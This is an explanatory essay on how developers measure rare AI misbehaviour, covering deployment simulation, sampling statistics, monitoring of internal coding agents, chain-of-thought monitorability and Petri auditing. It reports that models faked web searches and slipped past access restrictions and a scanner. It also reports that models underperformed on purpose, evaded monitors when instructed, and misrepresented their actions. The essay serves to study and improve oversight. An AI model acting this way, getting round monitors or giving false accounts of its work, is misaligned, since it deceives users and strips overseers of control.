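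The evidence for harm is mixed. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarize people's choices. Longer studies have trouble keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but they didn't randomly assign people to use the chatbots, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to them for company.

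Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't, so complaining to the chatbot can make its advice worse. Anthropic trained its next models on artificial versions of such situations. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, and it proposes interviewing users some time after they receive advice.

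## Calculator hacking and the statistics of rare misbehavior

Calculator hacking is a behavior that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which reached ChatGPT users in November 2025. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Unlike a person who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted, the user has no moment of realizing that something went wrong. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 models they studied.

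### A correct answer from a search that never happened

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a 30-year, $240,000 loan at 6%. The model uses the browser tool to do the calculation, gets the correct figure of $1,438.92, and replies as if it had looked the figure up. If the user finds the same number on a bank's website, they will probably trust the chatbot a little more. They can't see anything wrong with the answer even after checking it, so they have nothing to report. The evidence is in the record of tool calls, which shows a calculation instead of a search query.

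Only the model's account of where the answer came from is false. That hardly matters for a loan payment, but people often decide whether to check a claim by whether it has a source. A model with this habit might also falsely claim to have searched when the source matters, such as for this week's interest rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which implies that something in training rewarded it. Nothing suggests that the model was acting strategically, so the behavior counts as undisguised misbehavior.

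Calculator hacking was also rare. In GPT-5.4, a later model, it appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. Someone who sent ten messages a day would encounter it about once in nine months on average. Behavior this rare can easily go unnoticed in overall statistics. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2, based on monitors that read the chain of thought in large samples of A/B-test traffic. If GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking had tripled from 11 per 100,000 while everything else stayed the same, the deception rate would have risen from 1.6% to about 1.62%.

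### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Few people would think to write a test for a model that pretends to search when it is doing arithmetic. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues studied, doesn't require anyone to think of it. It has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
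2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that labels each category, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

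Because real users wrote the prompts, the mix of topics is realistic, and the candidate model has little reason to suspect a test.

The new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. The simulation would therefore miss a new model growing more encouraging over ten turns, as some models did in the sycophancy tests. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result concerned its forecasts for known categories.

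The fifth step checks the simulation, not the graders. If a grader misses half of all calculator hacking, it will do so both before and after release, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was twice as high.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of its 20 categories, 11 concerned disallowed content such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly covered misleading conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

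The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers committed to them before seeing the outcomes. They registered the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They revised it on April 20, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes the next day. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

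OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The study's headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. Across all tracked categories, including the misleading conduct, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

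The comparison is slightly biased against the difficult prompts. Three of their six misses were in the extremism category, where every model scored zero, so there was no direction to observe. Without those three, the difficult prompts score 7 of 10 against 9 of 10, a much less decisive difference.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can see which forecasts predict a large change, but not which rates will actually change by 1.5 times. In the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues published for disallowed content, 12 forecasts predicted a change of at least 1.5 times, and 10 of those got the direction right. That accuracy is still good, and it is closer to what the developer needs to know.

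The simulation compared less favorably with a simple baseline that assumed each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The baseline was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

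Some of its individual forecasts were impressive and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
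| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous rate. But it missed a rise of more than two and a half times in encouraging emotional reliance, which users are unlikely to complain about. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted would fall sharply. The real rate tripled, ending up 21 times higher than predicted. This category accounts for most of the simulation's shortfall against the simple assumption. Without it, the two methods would have been about equally accurate.

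To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that changes in what users asked could not explain any remaining gap between simulated and real rates. Most of the largest errors persisted, so they came from differences between the simulated product and the real one. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in the system that generated replies, which it says it has since fixed. If that is right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, but nobody can tell until OpenAI compares them with real traffic.

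Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Public data of that age can therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common, but little warning of a failure that depends on a new tool.

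### What an empty sample can rule out

All these rates belong to failures that occurred often enough to count. A sample with no failures in it also contains information, and the amount depends on its size. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing a certain failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

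$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3. Finding no failures in 700,000 conversations, roughly the number from GPT-5.4's deployment, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 233,000. OpenAI similarly puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

If a sample of one million conversations contains no failures, the true rate could still be three per million. At 500 million conversations a week, that would be 1,500 failures a week.

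By the same reasoning, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has just under a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, since $1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 30 million.

These figures assume that the monitor recognizes every case. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. If a model makes a particular error only on tax forms, even a large sample from a month when few people file taxes provides little evidence about the error rate in April.

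### From a single case to a pattern

A single strange reply in 700,000 conversations is easy to dismiss as a fluke. In planning its audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, the team assumed it would find any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. It allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Because the count can fall well below its average by chance, each kind must be common enough to produce about 20 cases on average. In 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. By the same standard, detecting a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take a sample of 200 million.

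The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found nothing new. For GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues say an audit of the simulated deployment would have found calculator hacking before release. That claim is retrospective, because OpenAI already knew about the behavior when it ran the test. Knowing what to look for makes it easier to build an audit that finds it, even for people who try not to let that knowledge influence them. The researchers call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one relatively common behavior.

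An unrealistic simulation can distort the estimate for a known problem, and it can also make a new problem so rare that the audit overlooks it. In the simulation for the GPT-5.4 forecast, calculator hacking occurred only 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, which is below the audit's threshold for a sample of 700,000. If the behavior had first appeared with GPT-5.4, a simulation of that size would have contained about 12 cases on average, with roughly a one-in-four chance of fewer than ten. The same number of real replies would have contained about 246.

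### False alarms and real cases

A developer that monitors all its traffic avoids the problem of small samples, but even a very good monitor sometimes flags harmless conversations. When real misbehavior is rare enough, nearly all the monitor's flags are false.

Take the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a monitor that catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. In a million conversations it will produce about 100 false flags and, on average, 0.1 real cases. The general formula for the share of flags that are real, with sensitivity *s*, prevalence *p* and false-positive rate *f*, is

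$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

which here gives about 0.1%. Over 500 million conversations the staff would receive 50,000 false flags along with 50 real ones. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 4,200 hours, and people who had just dismissed 900 false alarms in a row might well dismiss the real one too.

The same monitor would work well for calculator hacking. At GPT-5.4's rate, a million replies contain 352 real cases, so if the monitor also raised 100 false flags, nearly four in five of its flags would be correct. Finding more cases was fairly easy once somebody had described the behavior and written instructions for a grader.

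OpenAI's graders must have false-positive rates below 1 in 10,000 for at least some categories. The extremism grader flagged 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so even if every flag was wrong, its false-positive rate in that sample was about 1 in 125,000. A monitor with that rate would still produce eight false flags per million conversations, or 80 for every real case of the once-in-10-million failure.

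A second monitor could recheck whatever the first one flags. If its mistakes were equally rare and independent of the first one's, it would confirm only one false flag in 10,000, and most of the remaining flags would be real. But two AI models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's request for a convincing threat. The second check then removes far fewer false flags than it would if the mistakes were independent. Requiring stronger evidence before either monitor flags a transcript also reduces false flags, but usually means missing more real cases.

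### Sampling where failures are more likely

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. The evaluator takes more conversations from the groups where trouble is likely, then corrects for the imbalance. If group *h* makes up a share $W_h$ of all traffic and has a failure rate $p_h$, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

If every case of the once-in-10-million failure occurs in the 1% of conversations that involve, for example, medication doses, the rate within that group is 1 in 100,000. A million conversations from the group would contain about ten cases, compared with 0.1 in a million from all traffic. Multiplying the group's rate by 1% gives the overall rate.

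The method relies on a good guess about where the failures are. If half of them happen elsewhere, and the evaluator takes only a small sample there, that sample will almost certainly contain no failures. The estimate will then be half the true rate, with no sign in the data that anything is missing. AI can help with the guess. OpenAI's alignment blog describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

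Failures can also be rare because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The same question can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

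The base-rate problem also affects this experiment, because an AI judge labeled the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The actual judge was probably more accurate, because only 17.9% of requests to another model in the study, Olmo-3-7B, ever got a flagged answer. That implies at most about one false flag per 50,000 replies if such errors were spread evenly.

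Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which means drawing from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweighting. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from this unsafe version, and estimated the real model's harm rate as

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

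Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a reply under the real model and the unsafe model, and *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model gives a certain harmful reply 20% of the time and the real model gives it 0.002% of the time. Each appearance then counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. A hundred draws from the unsafe model will contain that reply about 20 times, and the formula gives 0.002%.

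This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the real model can. The researchers mixed some of the real model back in, which guarantees this in principle. In a limited sample, though, a reply that the unsafe version hardly ever gives will probably not appear, and the estimate will be too low. An unsafe version made by suppressing refusals may work well for estimating how often the real model helps a fraudster, but poorly for estimating how often it fakes a search.

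Related methods make similar trade-offs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activations, in a deliberately simple setting where the rare event was a single token (a word or part of a word). Pernice and Aranguri blended the small model Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant of itself, which let them estimate rare harmful behavior with 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. Their method also depends on the variant going wrong in the same ways as the original.

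### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The remaining remedy is to predict failures too rare to have appeared in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior on any one try. This probability is tiny for most prompts. The danger in a large deployment comes mainly from the few prompts where it is highest, and the highest value tends to rise as the number of prompts grows.

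They found that if $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in *n*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in a hundred elicits the behavior once in 100 million tries ($10^{-8}$) and the worst in a thousand once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will elicit the behavior once in a hundred tries ($10^{-2}$) and the worst in 100,000 once in ten ($10^{-1}$). A test of a thousand prompts, each tried once, would almost certainly have missed the behavior.

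The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Although a factor of ten is a wide margin, such forecasts can still distinguish a failure expected in the first week from one expected in the first year.

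Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The main risk is similar in both cases. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which shallow readings would not reveal, and a model might have a failure with its own trigger, unrelated to the prompts that came closest to causing trouble in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten data points make a forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set, and that the set may be too small to show the extreme cases. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, much less than the gap between a thousand test prompts and billions of daily requests. They also assume that people will ask the same sorts of things after release as in the test, but attackers adapt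 and new abilities attract new uses.

Stratified sampling, importance sampling and extrapolation can all make a rare failure easier to measure, but only after someone has defined it. Jones and colleagues need a test for whether a reply shows the behavior, and Angell and colleagues need a judge. In October 2025, a month before GPT-5.1 came out, nobody at OpenAI could have written such a test or judge for calculator hacking. Finding it required an audit that searched for unlisted problems, or a person who read the tool calls and wondered why a search query was an arithmetic problem.

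## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Somebody had to look at the model's tool calls to find calculator hacking. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to check the tool calls of its staff's coding agents, a system it disclosed in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that these agents are a sensitive case because they can use some of OpenAI's internal systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

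### What the monitor reads

The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full record of each session: user and developer messages, the agent's replies, its chain of thought, and its tool calls and their outputs. According to Tarre, it finishes its review within 30 minutes of the session's end, classifies suspicious behavior by category and severity, and alerts staff. Members of a safety team and a security team then investigate. They see only the sessions that look problematic, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other people read.

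Less than 0.1% of the traffic fell outside the monitoring, mainly from custom or local setups. That could still be many sessions, since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000. They aren't a random sample, because engineers probably build custom setups for unusual work. A clean record in the monitored traffic is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave in the unmonitored sessions.

The percentage also covers only internal coding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents can also create gaps in monitoring themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, cites a later disclosure by OpenAI that its agents had launched deployments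 with monitoring disabled.

### Five months of results

The system processed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 trajectories went to people for review.

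Most of the behavior OpenAI describes looks like excessive eagerness to finish the task. Agents worked around restrictions to do what the user had asked, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. Agents also tried to upload files to the public internet and to covertly pass instructions to the user. OpenAI found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

In one case, an agent ran into an access restriction, tried several ways around it, and eventually switched to an approach that complied. OpenAI read the earlier attempts and found that its own developer prompt had encouraged them. Rewording the prompt made such incidents rarer but didn't stop them.

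The zero at the highest severity level is harder to interpret because OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real work. If the monitor caught every case, finding none in 10 million trajectories would put the true rate below about 3 in 10 million, by the 3/*n* rule. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI concedes that this test is easier than real deployment in several ways.

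### What neither employees nor the monitor found

OpenAI also defends the monitor by pointing out that it flagged every interaction employees had reported through internal channels, as well as some they hadn't. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. The objection is right, and the statistics show how misleading the comparison with employee reports could be.

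Capture-recapture estimation uses two independent searches of the same population to estimate how many members both searches missed. Biologists count fish this way. Suppose they catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 80 and find marks on 20. The second catch included one in five of the marked fish, so it probably included about one in five of all the fish, which makes 400 in the lake. If the two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, with $m$ in common, the estimate is

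$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

The same formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, also works for errors in software. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections, where two reviewers replace the two catches. It also reports a set of reviews with no findings in common, so *m* was zero and the formula could not give an estimate.

OpenAI's result is at the opposite extreme. If the monitor flagged everything that employees reported, then $m$ equals the number of employee reports, those two numbers cancel, and the estimated total is exactly the number of cases the monitor flagged. In other words, the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. Now take an invented population of 1,000 real cases:

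| Kind of misbehavior | Real cases | Employees reported | Monitor flagged | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Subtle | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

The estimate is 20 × 400 / 20 = 400 cases. The monitor appears to have caught all of them, but it missed another 600, all subtle.

The method fails here because the searches aren't independent. Let *a* be the chance that employees report a given case, *b* the chance that the monitor flags it, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ their averages over all cases. If each search works separately on any given case, then in a large population

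$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}{\bar a\,\bar b}}$$

The covariance is positive when the cases that employees find easy are also easy for the monitor, and the estimate is then too low. In the example, the denominator is 2.5. A positive covariance seems likely in practice, because a deleted folder is easy to notice, while a slightly biased choice of test data in a long experiment can look reasonable both to the engineer who asked for it and to a model reading the transcript.

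The comparison is still of some use because employees know what they wanted, which the transcript may not show, so they could have reported cases that the monitor had no way to recognize. OpenAI found no such cases, which is mildly reassuring, though how reassuring depends on the number of reports. If there were only five reports, a monitor that catches 55% of the behavior employees report would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. With 100 reports, it would need to catch about 97% to have the same chance of catching them all. Anyone making a real estimate would also have to exclude alerts from deliberate tests, since those cases did not occur naturally.

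More data of the same kind would not solve this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the chance of encountering an output unlike any seen before falls toward zero as testing continues. But the paper warns that an imperfect failure labeler can miss failures, and a tester can see a failure many times without recognizing it. OpenAI has several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory, but they may miss the same failures.

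Developers can measure sensitivity better by planting cases, because they then know how many there are to find. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that the reviewer then escalates, and how long this takes. These figures are informative only if the planted cases resemble real ones, and it is hard to plant a subtle failure that nobody has thought of.

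Pistillo and colleagues also want to test the human reviewers. They compare this to airport security in the United States, where officials add fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. They know of no AI company that has published a comparable test. They add that even good results would probably overstate real performance, since both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

### The model that OpenAI took offline

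OpenAI's second disclosure concerned failures that its pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave employees limited access to it, under monitoring, then withdrew that access because of what the model did.

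In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub, and spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

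In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automatic scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the scanner. It said openly what it was doing, in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, but someone still had to read the comments to notice the misbehavior.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

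Many safeguards for AI assistants check each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These safeguards work badly when the harm depends on how several actions combine.

A hypothetical agent is asked to find out why a company's sales report loads slowly. It copies some real customer records into a test file, which its permissions allow. The next day it moves its test files into a shared folder so that a colleague can check them. Later it gives folder access to an outside contractor who is helping with the code. A manager might approve each step separately but would never have agreed to send customer records to the contractor. When the agent asks for approval to give the contractor access, the record showing that it copied customer data is two days old.

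Warning signs can also be too weak to notice one by one. Suppose a certain kind of step is 1.5 times as likely in a session that is going wrong as in a normal one. One such step is very weak evidence, but twelve of them, if independent, are about 130 times as likely in the bad session ($1.5^{12} \approx 130$). Making the single-step check stricter is not a good substitute for combining evidence across steps, because a check that wrongly stops one harmless step in a thousand would interrupt about a quarter of harmless 300-step sessions.

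The March monitor read whole sessions, but only after they ended. If an agent works for three days and goes wrong in the first hour, the review comes almost three days late. The July monitor reads the session as it runs and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This means false alarms cause little disruption, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

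Pausing matters because people take time to act even after a quick alert. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident from September 2026 in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

OpenAI also built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which it had been doing poorly. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

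The replay fairly tests whether OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence of how the new system would handle unfamiliar failures. The misses were also "low severity" partly by luck. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, praises OpenAI for pausing the model, but complains that the company didn't explain why the earlier system caught the behavior only after the fact, or how the new one would catch behavior nobody had anticipated.

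### Dependence on a readable chain of thought

Both monitoring systems are most useful when the model writes down what it is trying to do. A strange tool call could be a mistake, a reasonable experiment or an attempt to get around a rule, and the chain of thought often shows which it was. In a 2025 paper mentioned by Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers and others called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

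In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors.

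The model was told to hide in those tests, so they don't show that it hides anything in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and says that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. For undisguised misbehavior, the first finding may be more worrying, because a model that writes less about what it is doing gives the monitor less evidence, even if it isn't trying to conceal anything.

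In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The flag count alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed a larger share of its misbehavior. If Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80%, Sol gets 80 correct flags. Astra would get 40 if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. Less misbehavior is probably the main explanation, because the monitor also sees tool calls and OpenAI's other alignment tests point the same way.

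Training can accidentally make the problem worse. If a grader reads the chain of thought and penalizes any mention of cheating, a model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that strong enough pressure from such grading would cause one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar accident in a fraction of the company's training runs, which Anthropic traced to several misconfigurations.

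OpenAI responded to Astra partly by extending its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools. Its developer documentation says the monitoring system can stop a conversation, but warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

### What other developers have disclosed

GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. Google and Meta shared non-public information about how they monitored their internal agents when they joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies could redact any information they chose and could have withdrawn without anyone being told.

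Anthropic's monitoring had wider gaps than OpenAI's coding figure suggests OpenAI's monitoring had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found it didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It acknowledged that its monitoring had been weakest for evaluations, because it had generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts afterwards. Its first search of evaluation records for unintended internet access missed a set of transcripts containing another incident, which Anthropic found in August.

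Human review can also fail after software has caught a problem. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the artificial tasks on which models practice, for ways to cheat. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which the company says kept flawed environments in training longer.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents a week and that people read only about 50, after AI models have filtered and summarized the rest. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarizing or the human review, so nobody outside the company can tell how often those 50 include the transcripts that matter.

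## Red-teaming by people and by automated auditors

A monitor can flag misbehavior only after it has begun in real work. Red-teamers can choose the situation themselves, before release, which helps most with failures that depend on an unusual one. The overall rate of such a failure is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{situation})$$

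Suppose a situation arises once in a million conversations and the model misbehaves in a tenth of those cases, so the failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A developer who monitors ordinary traffic needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who recreates the situation needs only 29 attempts for the same chance, and can use an imaginary patient or bank account so that nobody gets hurt.

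However, the tester doesn't learn how often the situation arises. Somebody also has to think of the situation first, so red-teamers would probably have missed calculator hacking.

### How Petri audits a model

Running such tests by hand is slow because researchers have to write the scenario, set up any tools the model will use and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a free tool of the same name that uses AI models to do most of this work. Anthropic used it to rebuild one experiment in about 15 minutes, while the original took more than an afternoon.

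A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario. In one published example, a hospital patient believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip, but never says anything clearly implausible. An AI model called the auditor then plays everyone except the model under test, called the target. Anthropic lists seven things the auditor can do, including writing the target's system prompt, sending messages as the user, inventing tools, and making up the tools' results. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach.

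A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript. It first picks out relevant quotations, which makes it less likely to invent details, and then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read themselves.

For the launch, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each tested model produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, mostly in extreme scenarios.

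Anthropic also noticed that models working as agents in fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders. In follow-up tests, it changed one detail at a time, which nobody can do with ordinary traffic. Models were less likely to go outside the company when its leaders seemed uninvolved. Some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the water was harmless. Anthropic suspects the models were partly responding to how the story read, as if playing a role in it.

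These scores don't measure how common a behavior is, because the average depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. Anthropic therefore advises using them mainly to compare models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeated the tests with 181 seed instructions and newer models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

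Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will trust the results. There was some reason to worry about neutrality, since GPT-5 as a judge rated OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did.

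### How well the judge agrees with people

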